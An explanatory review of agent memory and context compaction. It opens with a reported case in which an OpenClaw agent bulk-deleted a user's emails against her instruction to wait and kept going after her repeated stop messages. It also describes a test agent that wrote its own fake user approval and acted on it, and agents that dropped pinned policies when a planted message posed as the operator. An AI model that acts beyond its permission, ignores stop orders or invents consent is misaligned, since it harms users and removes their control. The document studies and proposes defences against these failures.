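Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox. In a reply reprinted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she wrote that the workflow had been working there "for weeks" and that she had become overconfident. She then asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she wrote that the real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction".

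Her screenshots show the agent running commands that searched her mail and deleted it in bulk. In a comment within the commands, the agent proposed a "Nuclear option" to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. In the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, and then "STOP OPENCLAW". The commands continued until she ran to the Mac mini and stopped the agent there.

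Reports differ on how many emails Summer Yue lost. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, gives the number as over 200, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* gives it as "hundreds". The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page lists the case as an attempt to delete emails. The post that Willison reproduces gives no number.

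All of this is Yue's own account. The screenshots support what she says about the deletions and the ignored messages, but they don't show the summary that supposedly left out her instruction. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, a digest of TechCrunch's report, describes compaction as what she "believes" happened. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an entry in its incident monitor, is an AI-generated summary. None of these accounts cites the session log, which would show whether the summary left out her instruction.

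Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept deleting after Yue told it to stop. She sent her stop messages after the deletions had begun, so the compaction she blamed can't have removed them. OpenClaw may have held new messages until the agent finished its current run, but that is a guess. A better summary might have prevented the deletions, but it wouldn't have helped her stop them.

### Running the inbox again

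In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with a simulated mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens. They gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b tools to list, read and delete emails. The user asked the agent to suggest deletions, added "don't act until I tell you to", and told it to keep going until it had covered the whole inbox. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it once, using the same summary prompt as OpenClaw. A scripted user then sent a phrase such as "Keep going" that did not authorize any deletion.

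In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. In one of these, the summary had turned the task into deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten. OpenClaw's summary prompt has a section for constraints and preferences, yet the summary left out the rule requiring approval for deletions in 75 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 (37 per cent) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept the rule (8 per cent).

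The 100 sessions are weaker evidence than they appear to be, because the researchers made only 20 summaries and continued each one five times with different phrases. The 25 sessions that kept the rule therefore come from only five summaries. The researchers also ran no sessions past 100,000 tokens without compaction. The agent had less occasion to delete anything early in the task, when it was still reading the mailbox and collecting suggestions.

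In another set of continuations, the researchers repeated the rule in the user's first message after compaction. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, it wrote a statement resembling the user's approval and acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. So the missing rule probably explains somewhat more than half of the 30 bad sessions, and the rest would probably have gone wrong anyway.

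### How many rules survive a summary

Wang and colleagues then measured the loss over many kinds of rule. They define a side constraint as a user's instruction about how to carry out a task, which keeps applying until the user changes it. Their test uses 15 such rules, three from each of five types:

- **Action** rules limit what the agent may do, such as not sending email on the user's behalf.
- **Information** rules limit what it may reveal, such as the user's name.
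- **Process** rules govern how it works, such as searching the web before answering.
- **Preference** rules settle choices between equally good answers, such as metric over imperial units.
- **Output** rules govern the form of the reply, such as writing numbers as words.

The researchers put each rule into the first user message of 50 long histories, giving 750 cases for each compaction method and scenario. The histories, about 100,000 tokens each, came from agents using tools, agents doing web research, and people chatting with ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still contained the rule, and agreed with a human annotator on all 50 summaries they both read. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the summary kept the rule.

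| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less important words | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
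| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The paper's overall average of 17 per cent weights all eight methods equally, including two that don't write summaries. The last two rows come from a smaller test, with about 300 cases per scenario and histories of 220,000 tokens. With the right prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept nearly every rule in the research histories, so the loss isn't inevitable, but with the same prompt it lost more than nine in ten rules in the chats.

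The chats are artificial because the researchers joined an average of 128 separate conversations to reach 100,000 tokens, so a rule from the first one had to be kept through more than a hundred changes of subject. They also tested 126 rules that people had written in real software bug reports, using the logs of the agents that worked on those reports. No method kept more than 28.6 per cent of those rules.

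Summaries of longer histories lose more rules. In the tool-use scenario, about 90 per cent survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote 533 tokens on average for a history of 10,000 and 631 for one of 100,000, so ten times as much text had to fit in almost the same space. Summaries also lost earlier rules more often. At 100,000 tokens, the same model kept 36 per cent of the rules in the first message, 57 per cent of those in the middle and 80 per cent of those in the last message. Yue's request came before the agent read the inbox, so her rule was where summaries lose the most.

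Users can't do much about this by changing their wording. Rules survived more often when they began with "This is an important constraint", but in the tool-use scenario this raised gpt-oss-120b's survival rate only from 24.4 to 38.3 per cent. Process rules did worst on average, and nearly worst in Salle and colleagues' coding sessions.

### Whether the agents then broke the rule

To test behaviour, Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a request to which the rule applied and two possible responses, only one of which followed the rule. The table gives the percentage of times the model chose that response. The same model wrote the summaries, using OpenClaw's prompt.

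| What the model could read | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history without the rule | 46.1 | 49.1 | 51.2 |
| Summary of a history that contained the rule | 60.7 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| Full history with the rule in the first message | 65.1 | 70.7 | 59.2 |
| Summary with the rule added after it | 98.4 | 96.1 | 95.1 |

After compaction, the model followed the rule only slightly more often than a model that had never seen it. It almost always followed the rule when the rule came just before the request. The researchers got a similar result when they repeated the test on six of the rules with a model that could write freely and call tools. That model obeyed in 31.8 per cent of cases after compaction and in 99.7 per cent when the researchers added the rule after the summary.

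Losing the bug-report rules did less harm. Agents obeyed 80 to 86 per cent of them after compaction, even with the method that kept fewer than 1 per cent. A competent programmer would probably follow many of these rules anyway, such as not changing some existing behaviour. Losing a rule does the most harm when the agent's natural next step would break it.

### Company policies

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found the same thing with company policies. In each test session, an early message sets a policy, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then does routine work until the program compacts the history, and afterwards a user asks for something the policy forbids. A script checks whether the agent's tool call has the forbidden effect, so no model has to judge the outcome. Chen ran nine such tasks three times each on seven models.

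With the policy in view, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30 per cent of runs, and when Chen never gave them a policy, they did the forbidden thing in 47 per cent. The rates after compaction ranged from 0 per cent for GLM-5.1 and 4 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 59 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. Chen remarks that compacting a policy can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek did the forbidden thing in 59 per cent of runs after compaction and 37 per cent without a policy. That difference, 16 of 27 runs against 10 of 27, could be chance, and the average rate over all seven models was lower after compaction than without a policy.

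Compaction increased violations most for policies that a model has no reason to follow on its own. Violations of arbitrary house rules, such as a $100 purchase limit, rose from 0 to 50 per cent. Violations of rules that models tend to follow from their safety training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 percentage points. "Suggest deletions but wait" is a house rule, since deleting old newsletters is otherwise normal for an email assistant.

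The best evidence that the missing text causes the violations comes from GLM-5.1. It never broke the rule when the policy was visible in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60 per cent of runs when Chen gave it a summary without the policy, and in none when Chen put the policy back into the same summary. The model that writes the summary also matters more than the model that acts on it. On the house rules, GLM broke the policy in 7 per cent of runs with its own summaries and in 53 per cent with DeepSeek's.

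The 30 per cent figure depends on how short the summaries must be. Chen set a tight word limit to force a choice about what to keep. In a separate test, cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 lowered the share of policies that survived from 88 to 23 per cent and raised violations from 7 to 28 per cent. But the failure also appeared with software that developers use. With the summarizer from LangMem, a memory library, DeepSeek broke the policy in 95 per cent of 20 runs and GLM in 70 per cent.

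Chen's remedy is constraint pinning. The program copies each rule into a protected buffer, leaves that buffer out of compaction, and puts the rule back word for word after every summary. Pinning reduced violations to zero for all seven models, and the pinned text averaged about 47 tokens. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious either. They completed 99 per cent of permitted requests with pinning, against 90 per cent when the policy was merely in the context.

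### Would a raw log have prevented it?

An agent that never compacted would still have had Yue's instruction in its context. This is possible for some inboxes, since the 157,000-token mailbox in the re-run would fit several times over into a million-token window. But having the text in the window may not be enough. In the obedience table above, models given the full history obeyed a rule in its first message in only 59 to 71 per cent of cases, against 95 per cent or more when the rule came last. With two smaller models, including the rule in the full history made almost no difference. Qwen3-30B obeyed in 45.7 per cent of cases with it and 44.5 per cent without it.

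Chen's uncompacted test doesn't contradict this, because 5,900 tokens is a very short history. Chen cites *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) as evidence that rules can fade without deletion. Gamage gave models a scripted debugging job in which they read a policy file at turn 2. The file had three requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibitions, such as a ban on bullet points. At a turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a long report, and a program checked it against all eight rules.

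The contexts never exceeded about 35,000 tokens and were never compacted. Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73 per cent of its reports at turn 5, 33 per cent at turn 16 and 20 per cent at turn 25. It included the required incident number every time. Gamage's explanation is that obeying a requirement leaves an example in the model's earlier replies for it to copy, while obeying a prohibition does not.

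The title overstates the results. Gamage recorded per-rule results for only four of the twelve models. Most of the decline comes from the ban on bullet points, which are the natural format for an incident report. Mistral obeyed the ban on the word "however" in at least 90 per cent of reports at every depth. Qwen 3.5 also often failed to meet a requirement, which was to end each reply with a fixed marker. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of 363 trials. All eight rules concern formatting, and Gamage acknowledges that nobody has tested whether models stop following a rule like "never reveal API keys" at the same rate. So a model can stop following a prohibition that is still in its context, but how often depends heavily on the model and the rule.

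In *Remember When It Matters*, a study from Meta AI, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this wider problem "behavioral state decay". Requirements, failed attempts and diagnoses stop influencing the agent's next step, even though they may still be in the context. They tried to counter it with a second model, the memory agent. At every step, it reads the last eight messages, updates a list of facts and past attempts, and either sends the working agent a short reminder or sends nothing. In one simulated airline conversation, a customer claimed Gold status although the records listed him as a regular member. Without reminders, the working agent compensated him based on his claim. The memory agent reminded the working agent to rely on the verified records.

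With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 61.8 per cent of 278 customer-service tasks, up from 55.0, and 39 of 85 command-line tasks, up from 32. These gains don't prove that decay caused the original failures, because Sonnet also got advice from a stronger model. Without its list, the memory agent could only comment on recent messages, but Sonnet still completed 60.8 per cent of the service tasks. When Opus 4.6 did the work itself, reminders added only about 2.5 percentage points on each benchmark.

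An agent could also keep the log outside its window and search it, but it needs a reason to search. A question about a snack bar can lead an agent to look for allergies, but "Keep going" has nothing in common with "don't action until I tell you to", and an agent whose summary describes the task as deleting spam has no sign that anything is missing. A log on disk would have shown Yue afterwards what the summary left out, but it probably wouldn't have protected her emails unless the program looked up the rules automatically.

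### Keeping the rule in every call

A program can repeat the rule word for word in every call, as pinning does after each compaction, for a few cents over a long session. Always putting the rule at the end of the prompt, after the stored log, keeps it close to the agent's next decision and keeps the log in the cache. Gamage also recommends restating prohibitions every few turns, but infers this from the decline, since none of the experiment's three arms did so.

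Finding the rules is harder. An operator's policy is easy to pin, but Yue typed her rule into a chat message. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and copy any lasting rule into a separate list, with a short quotation from the message that works much like a provenance link. With this list after the summary, 90 to 95 per cent of the rules survived, and the model obeyed in 93 to 96 per cent of cases. Asking the summarizer itself to preserve every constraint kept at most 37.6 per cent of the rules in the chats.

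The list was weakest on action rules like Yue's, catching 88 per cent on average and 83 per cent in the chats. The procedure the researchers describe also only adds rules, so if Yue had later approved the deletions, the list would still have included the instruction to wait. Agents also broke pinned rules in 17 per cent of runs when Chen planted a recent message that posed as the operator and cancelled the policy. Labelling the rule as impossible to override lowered this only to 10 per cent.

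### Bringing the rule back when it matters

Meta's memory agent repeats information only when it seems relevant. This suits details too numerous to put in every call, such as which commands have already failed. It is a poor fit for a short rule that would be harmful to break, because the memory agent has to recognize when the rule applies, and running the agent adds a model call at every step. Qwen3.5-27B, when not trained for this role, made a larger Qwen model slightly worse at command-line tasks than it was with no reminders.

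Wu and colleagues conclude that selective reminders work better than a reminder at every step, but their evidence is weak. Sonnet completed 61.5 per cent of the service tasks with a reminder at every step and 61.2 per cent with selective reminders. Selective reminders did better only when the three types of customer service count equally, by 64.3 per cent to 63.5. Showing the agent the whole list at every step did worse, at 58.6 per cent, so keeping reminders short seems to help more than timing them.

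### Enforcing the rule in software

The other option is to make the forbidden action impossible. In the simulated mailbox, the delete tool ran whenever the agent called it. If the program had asked the user to confirm each deletion, the emails would have stayed in the mailbox even if the agent had lost the instruction, misread it or invented an approval. Chen's benchmark shows that such checks are often easy to write. Its program already tests whether each tool call emails an outsider or exceeds the spending limit, and a developer could run the same check before the call instead of after it.

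The check has to cover every way the agent could take the action. Yue's agent worked through a command line, so it could still have deleted email with other commands if one delete tool had been locked. Read-only access to the mailbox would have been safer and was all the agent needed to suggest deletions. Yue's four messages didn't stop the agent, but a button that ends its process would have.

Software can block an email or a purchase, but it can't easily check whether an agent favors primary sources or has followed the approach the user asked for, so rules like these have to stay in the text the model reads. Someone also has to set the permissions in advance, because typing "don't action until I tell you to" into a chat doesn't change what the agent can do.

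## Changed facts and repeated errors: where an append-only log goes wrong

An append-only log keeps a statement after it stops being true. If a user tells her assistant in January that she lives in Leeds and in March that she has moved to Bristol, the log holds both messages, and a search for her address can return either one. The log also holds the agent's failed attempts, and the agent may copy them. Verbatim text did well in the tests on old conversations, but most of the questions in those tests were about things that had not changed.

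### A tool that stops working

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when stored experience becomes wrong. A simulated agent works through 160 tasks. For each one it picks a tool and learns whether the tool worked, and successful choices go into its memory. The tasks come in four phases of 40: stable, light drift, full reversal and return. In the full reversal, the simulation starts accepting a different tool. The tasks look much the same, and the agent gets no notice of the change. The table shows how often the agent succeeded during that phase, averaged over 50 runs.

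| Memory | Success during full reversal |
|---|---|
| None | 30.9% |
| Append-only, every entry open to retrieval | 21.0% |
| Last-write-wins | 21.0% |
| Reactive forgetting, which clears the memory after a failure | 79.6% |
| TEPA without its revocation step | 21.1% |
| TEPA | 95.0% |

Append-only memory worked well until the reversal. Afterwards the agent kept retrieving the old tool and performed worse than it did with no memory.

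Last-write-wins keeps only the newest entry for each kind of task, but it failed to adapt to the change here because the program wrote an entry only after a success. When the agent retrieved the old tool and failed, the program wrote nothing, so the old entry was still the newest when the next task came.

TEPA counts failures as well. Each entry records a kind of task, a tool, the number *s* of results that supported it and the number *f* that contradicted it. The program estimates the entry's reliability as (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2) and retires the entry if the estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five results. An entry with ten successes would need 25 failures to fall that far, so a separate rule retires an entry when its recent success rate drops below 0.34. The program moves retired entries to an archive that ordinary searches skip. TEPA's 95 per cent means about two failures in 40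 tasks, and these came mostly in the first few tasks after the change.

Retiring entries therefore recovered 74 points during the reversal. That alone would have given TEPA an 18.5-point lead over append-only memory across all 160 tasks, but its actual lead was 16.7. So TEPA must have done about two points worse on average in the other three phases, perhaps because it waits for three supporting results before proposing a new entry.

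Zhou and colleagues also state when a memory becomes worse than none. Suppose a search returns an outdated entry with probability ξ, and the agent follows it with probability η. The outdated entry then lowers accuracy by ξη, and the memory does net harm if this exceeds the benefit *b* of the entries that are still correct. If a search returns the old address 60 per cent of the time and the agent follows it half the time, the correct entries must raise accuracy by more than 30 points for the memory to help.

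### How far the result carries

Fixed rules chose the agent's actions in these simulations, including in a version that ran real tools on real files and gave nearly the same scores. The 21 per cent therefore describes an agent that trusts whatever it retrieves, whereas a language model might try another tool after seeing one fail three times. In a separate test, the language model DeepSeek-v4-Flash answered questions about a list of facts in which later statements replaced earlier ones. It got 58.3 per cent right with append-only memory and 89.0 per cent with TEPA. Last-write-wins also scored 89.0 per cent, because the list stated each new fact outright and the program could store it without waiting for an action to succeed.

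On a much longer list, append-only memory scored 35.0 per cent and TEPA scored zero. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of choosing which parts of so much text to put in the prompt, which retiring entries doesn't solve. TEPA also depends on recognizing that two entries are about the same thing. When the researchers corrupted 20 per cent of the labels that identify the kind of task, TEPA's score in the reversal fell from 95.0 to 77.7 per cent.

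The log had its worst result in their test on changing user preferences, where memory in general did poorly. After the preferences reversed, append-only memory succeeded 13.8 per cent of the time, against 83.7 per cent with no memory. Having no memory worked well because the current session already contained the user's latest feedback. A version of TEPA that tries out new entries before using them reached 87.2 per cent, but over the whole stream it was only 0.2 percentage points ahead of having no memory. It avoided the harm the log caused but added little benefit.

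### An agent's own mistakes as examples

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) measured how stored errors affect later tasks in AgentDriver, a driving agent. With every method of adding records to memory, the agent did worse than when the errors were replaced with correct driving. Performance still dropped within 500 runs when the researchers put errors into the starting memory and added nothing afterwards.

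Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied how the same kind of error can recur by a longer route, through written lessons. A model writes a mistaken rule, the agent acts on it, and the log records the mistaken action. When the model later extracts lessons from that log, it may write the same rule again. Deleting the rule doesn't end this cycle, which the researchers call "error reproduction", because the transcripts the rule influenced are still there.

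Three open models attempted tasks from ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and was then tested on unseen tasks with its memory frozen. The table averages results across the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| What the agent kept | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
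| Transcripts of its attempts, with outcomes | 53.5% |
| Rules and summaries | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Transcripts, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |

Memory usually helped, despite the paper's title. Agents that could retrieve their transcripts, including failures, beat agents without memory in all nine combinations. They also beat agents that had both transcripts and rules in seven of the nine, so adding rules to the transcripts usually made agents worse.

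The method in the last row, Anti-Persistence, keeps every transcript and outcome. Before a task, the program chooses one of four ways to use them. It can show the agent up to five similar records unchanged, or have a model extract action patterns from successful attempts, write a plan from them, or write warnings by comparing failed attempts with a successful one. It chooses mainly by how well each option worked on the ten most similar past tasks. In the paper's constructed example, the agent has to heat an egg and put it on the table. Its log includes a failed attempt to heat a tomato that it wasn't holding, and another where it put a potato down before heating it. The model uses these to write two warnings for the egg task. A failed attempt can thus help an agent if the record includes the outcome and something explains what went wrong.

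The program discards the warnings after the task. A warning that suited the egg task may not suit the next one, and discarding a mistaken warning limits its direct harm to one task. The researchers also ran a version that stored the warnings for reuse. On ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout completed 54.7 per cent of tasks when the program discarded the warnings and 26.7 per cent when it kept them. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 96.0 per cent with discarding and 92.7 per cent without. Discarding also did better on WebShop, by 12.3 points with Llama-4-Scout and 6.7 with Qwen3-Coder-Next.

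These results are better evidence for discarding guidance than for the cycle proposed to explain them. Wang and colleagues flagged rules that coincided with lower success, then examined the rules that models later wrote from transcripts made under the flagged ones. In most of the six settings they checked, these later rules were also flagged more often than others, but the researchers had no group sizes and say they cannot infer cause from the comparison. They also concede that temporary guidance can influence the transcripts, and that discarding it means losing rules that would have been reliable.

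### A correction as a new entry

A designer can accept all of this and still keep every entry in the log. The append-only memory in the TEPA study did badly because every entry remained retrievable, and TEPA itself archives its retired entries. An append-only system can record a correction as a new entry that marks the older one as invalid, then search only the entries that are still valid. For example, the amend command in *WorldDB* (2026), a memory engine for agents, writes a new memory with a "supersedes" link to the old one and leaves the old text unchanged.

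Qin and Lu (2026) explain in *Memory of Memory* why the link from a new entry to the one it replaced matters. Suppose an assistant records that a client's budget is $30,000, then reads that it has risen to $50,000. A week later, the user says the increase was a mistake. A memory that overwrites old values has lost the $30,000 figure. A plain log still contains it but doesn't mark it as the figure that $50,000 replaced. With the link, a program can go back one entry and restore it.

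For each new fact, their system can replace the current value, mark it as having been wrong, withdraw it, or keep two conflicting values until a later message resolves the conflict. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise warns against always treating the newest statement as the correct one. A fact may have changed, the stored version may have been wrong from the start, or two facts may both be true in different circumstances, as when someone has a weekday flat in London and a family home in York.

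In Qin and Lu's test with chains of revisions, their system stayed at 100 per cent as the chains grew, while a method that had to reassemble the chain for each question fell to 25 per cent. When a user withdrew a mistaken update, their system always recovered the earlier value, while a memory that overwrote old values never did. On the LongMemEval questions about changed facts, dropping superseded messages from the search results cut the share of outdated answers from 19.4 to 10.9 per cent. Overall accuracy was about the same as the best rival's, which suggests that the links matter most when facts change repeatedly or someone withdraws a correction.

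### A user who moves house twice

Suppose a user sends her assistant three messages. On 5 January she writes, "My home address is 12 Mill Lane, Leeds." On 10 March she mentions that she moved to Bristol on the 1st. On 5 September the assistant sends a parcel to Bristol. On 20 September she writes, "We've been in York since the 1st, so could you find us a dentist?"

A plain log contains everything needed to answer any question about the address. But a search for "home address" matches the January message best, because that message states the address outright, while the York message is mainly about a dentist. If the model reads only that result, it sends the next parcel to Leeds. Dates on the messages help if all three reach the model, but they don't show when each address stopped being right, since, as *Time and Space* (2026) points out, a timestamp on a memory is not a period during which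 a fact was true.

After a user moves from Bristol to York, a rewritten summary might say only "lives in York". That is enough to get the next parcel to her, but the assistant can't use it to say where she lived in June or why a parcel went to Bristol in September. If the model had mistaken a stay in a York holiday let for a move, the summary would also have lost the right address. Some products leave little trace of such changes. *TOKI* (2026) reports a test in which Mem0 received the fact that Alice's manager was Bob and then that it was Carol. Mem0's history had no entry naming Bob as the replaced value.

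A log with validity dates gives each fact two pairs of dates, one for when the fact was true and one for when the system treated it as current.

| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home is in Leeds | unknown | 1 March | 5 January | 10 March |
| Home is in Bristol | 1 March | 1 September | 10 March | 20 September |
| Home is in York | 1 September | | 20 September | |

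For the next parcel, the program looks for the row with no end date and finds York. For the user's address in June, it looks for the row whose true dates include June and finds Bristol. To explain why the 5 September parcel went where it did, it looks for the row that it had recorded but not yet retired on that day. That row also gives Bristol, although the user had been in York for four days. *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes this last kind of search as the one for audits, because it reconstructs a past answer and not only the past state of the world.

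Zep, a memory system for agents, works roughly this way. Its engine, Graphiti, stores facts as links in a graph, such as one from the user to York. According to *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), it keeps both timelines and resolves a contradiction by marking the old fact as no longer valid, without overwriting it. Adding an end date changes an old record, so only the original messages beneath the graph are strictly append-only. A stricter design can store the end date as a new entry and have a program compute the table from the entries.

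The dates have to be right, which is hard because a model must work out from "since the 1st" that the move happened nineteen days before the message. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a system that skips this step and ends the old fact when the new one arrives. In the example, it would wrongly place the user in Bristol until 20 September. A move also affects facts that no message mentions, such as her Bristol dentist or her route to work. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) cites a recent benchmark, STALE, that tests for such implicit conflicts.

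The search must use the dates as well. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticizes Zep for ignoring time when it retrieves facts. If so, a search can still return the Leeds address, and the model has to notice its end date. *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zep, with GPT-4o-mini, correctly answered 74.4 per cent of LongMemEval's questions about changed facts. The paper's own system, which adds, merges or skips facts and has no forgetting step, answered 88.9 per cent correctly. The comparison comes from a competitor, but it gives no sign that validity dates alone produce better results on questions where a fact has changed only once or twice.

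### When a person asks to be forgotten

Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right to have an organization erase their personal data "without undue delay" on certain grounds, for example if they withdraw the consent the organization relied on or the organization no longer needs the data. Exceptions apply, for instance when a law requires the organization to keep the data. The section on the Hugging Face breach covers legal duties to keep data in more detail.

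Retiring an entry doesn't erase it. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), the delete command fills in the end dates without physically removing anything. WorldDB's documentation describes its purge command as retiring a group of memories. If the user asked either system to erase her old addresses, it would stop returning them in ordinary searches but still store them.

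Ding and colleagues describe the most severe form of the conflict, in which a signed ledger forbids any revision, so its operator cannot fulfil an erasure request without breaking that rule. Such ledgers often use a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone removes or alters one entry, the fingerprint in the next entry no longer matches. In an ordinary database, though, "append-only" is just a permission setting. The operator can delete the row and add an entry that records the erasure without repeating the deleted content.

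Removing a message from the log isn't enough to delete its contents, which have usually spread to summaries, embeddings, cached prompts and learned skills. Ding and colleagues cite studies in which deleted information came back when someone asked for it indirectly or under another name. If each copy links to its source, a program can find the affected copies, withdraw them and rebuild them without the deleted message. A summary that a model has rewritten many times may have lost those links. Deleting information only from a summary can fail too. If a program rebuilds a user's profile from the log every week, an address she deletes only from the profile will return at the next rebuild.

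Users may not know what to ask an assistant to delete. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 entries in real assistants' memories, which found that the systems had created 96 per cent of them without the user's express authorization. They also note that ChatGPT's users have to delete saved memories, chats, files and data in connected apps separately. None of the 435 works they surveyed gives a formal method for deleting information from every entry, index, summary and later action and proving that it is gone.

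### What deleting a key does

A developer can keep a hash-chained log and still make one person's text unreadable. The program encrypts each entry before adding it and stores the keys in a separate database that allows deletion. To carry out an erasure request, it deletes the key, which makes the text unreadable in every copy of the log, including backups that would be hard to edit. The encrypted bytes don't change, so the hash chain remains valid, and an auditor can still see that an entry existed and when. With one key per entry instead of one per user, the program can erase a single message without erasing all of that user's text, and a million 32-byte keys take up only 32 megabytes.

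Deleting the key does not erase copies of the text outside the encrypted log. The search index and the summaries hold their own versions, because an agent can only search or summarize text it can read. The model provider may have kept the prompts. Restoring a backup of the key database can undo the deletion, and the log's unencrypted details, such as user names, times and message lengths, may still reveal a good deal. Her husband's message about the move to York may also be in the log under his own key.

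It is not entirely clear whether destroying the key to an encrypted log entry counts as erasure under the GDPR, which doesn't define the term. The GDPR treats information as personal as long as someone could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used, so encrypted text is still personal data while anyone holds the key. Once every copy of the key is gone, an operator can argue that the remaining data identifies nobody, but this depends on the encryption holding up for as long as the log exists.

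Keeping personal text out of the permanent log avoids that dependence. The chain holds only a pointer to each message and a fingerprint computed with a secret key. To erase a message, the operator deletes it from the ordinary database, along with its key. If the fingerprint didn't use a key, anyone could compute the fingerprints of "lives in Leeds", "lives in Bristol" and so on for every city until one matched.

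## Summaries that point back to the log: TierMem and Lossless Context Management

A program can keep the raw log unchanged and use summaries as an index to it. Each summary links to the log passages it is based on. The agent reads the summary first and opens those passages if the summary doesn't answer the question.

The model still writes the entries before anyone asks a question, but any detail it leaves out remains in the log. However, the agent has to notice that it needs to look there.

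### The peanut question in TierMem

TierMem, which Zhu and colleagues built for conversations, stores the log in pages of about 1,000 tokens, with the time and speaker on every line. Once a page is full, it never changes, and a model writes short entries from it, replacing pronouns with names and words like "tomorrow" with dates. The program itself attaches the page's identifier to each entry, so the model can't invent a link.

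Suppose the page from week one contains the user's message about her severe peanut allergy, but the entry made from it mentions only her dietary preferences for a birthday dinner. In week nine she asks whether a snack bar is safe to eat. TierMem searches the entries by meaning and finds this one. A small model, the router, reads the question and the entries and decides whether the agent can answer from the entries or must escalate to the log. The router is instructed to accept the entries only if they state the answer directly. This entry doesn't name an unsafe food, so the router should escalate.

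The program then opens the linked page, and a model extracts the relevant facts, each with an exact quotation. Ordinary code searches the pages for the quotation to confirm where it came from. If it finds no exact match, it counts shared words instead, which is a weaker check. A planning step decides whether the facts are sufficient or the program should search again, for at most three rounds. In this example, the first page is enough, and the agent can compare the allergy with the bar's ingredients.

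TierMem can then save the peanut allergy as a new entry linked to the same page, or merge it into the vague entry. A merged entry keeps the links from both entries. TierMem may then be able to answer the next question about food from the entry alone.

The system is more likely to fail if the search returns an entry that resembles an answer. If the user once said she loves this brand of snack bar, the router might accept that entry and never open the page about the allergy.

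### What the router saves

Zhu and colleagues tested TierMem on the 1,540 answerable questions in LoCoMo, with write-back switched off. They also tested one version that used only the entries and another that searched the log pages for every question.

| What the agent uses | Correct answers | Input tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary entries only | 75.5% | 260 | 1.24 |
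| Entries, plus the log when the router escalates | 85.1% | 3,396 | 6.76 |
| The log for every question | 87.3% | 7,398 | 17.18 |

The router recovered 9.6 of the 11.8 points lost by relying on entries alone. The paper reports a saving of 54.1 per cent in input tokens, but its count of 3,396 tokens leaves out another 584 that the router reads. Including those, the saving is 46 per cent. Neither percentage accounts for the tokens used to write the entries.

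The saving depends on how many questions need the log. The router escalated 39 per cent of questions to it. A question answered from entries took about 850 input tokens, including the router's, and an escalated one took about 8,900, more than the average when the agent always used the log. At those rates, routing stops saving tokens once about four in five questions need the log.

TierMem did less well on LongMemEval, where it answered 75.2 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 80.8 per cent using the log and 67.8 per cent using entries alone. On questions about facts that had changed, it scored 74.4 per cent, no better than entries alone (75.6 per cent) and well below the log (84.6 per cent). This is probably because an outdated entry can state an answer, so the router does not go on to check the log.

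### What the links add

To measure the effect of the links, the researchers removed them and had the program search all the pages by keyword whenever the router escalated. Overall accuracy fell from 85.1 to 83.6 per cent, and accuracy on escalated questions fell from 81.7 to 77.5 per cent.

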